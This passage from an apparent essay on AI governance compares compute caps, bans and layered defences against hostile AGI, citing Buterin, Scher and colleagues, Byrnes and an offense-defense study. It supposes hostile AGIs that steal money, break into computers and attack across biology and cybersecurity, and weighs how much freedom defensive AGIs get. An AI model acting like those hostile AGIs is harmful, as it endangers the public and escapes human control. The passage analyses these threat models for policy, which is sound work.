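Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. If milder rules were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial chips would stop working unless international bodies reauthorised them each week, but personal computers would be exempt. He calls this a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. If better methods alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of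 three each year, they would cancel even a 99% cut in about four years.

Scher and colleagues do not think defence can replace a ban. They argue that superintelligence might create new kinds of weapons, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, but they do not estimate how likely each example is.

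*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* reaches a similar but less certain conclusion. It judges that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while the balance in other areas is unclear or depends on the situation. Several imperfect layers of defence can be effective in combination. For example, three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together stop 99.2%. But an attacker may need to succeed in only one area. In that case, with the same three layers in each of four areas, defenders would have about a 97% chance of surviving one AGI that attacked in all four, but only a 73% chance of surviving ten such AGIs.

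Defensive AGIs would also have to obey the law, whereas a hostile one could steal money and break into computers. The defenders might have more money, public trust and help from the authorities, but they would need permission to use these advantages. Byrnes has a similar worry that people would not trust controlled AGIs enough. A government could give its defensive AGI more freedom, but a mistake in the AGI's goals would then be much more dangerous.

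Better defences are still worth building during a ban because they would make a missed project less likely to be fatal. Good enough defences would remove the need to find every rival project, which solving alignment alone would not do. But nobody could fully test them without building the kind of AGI they were meant to stop.
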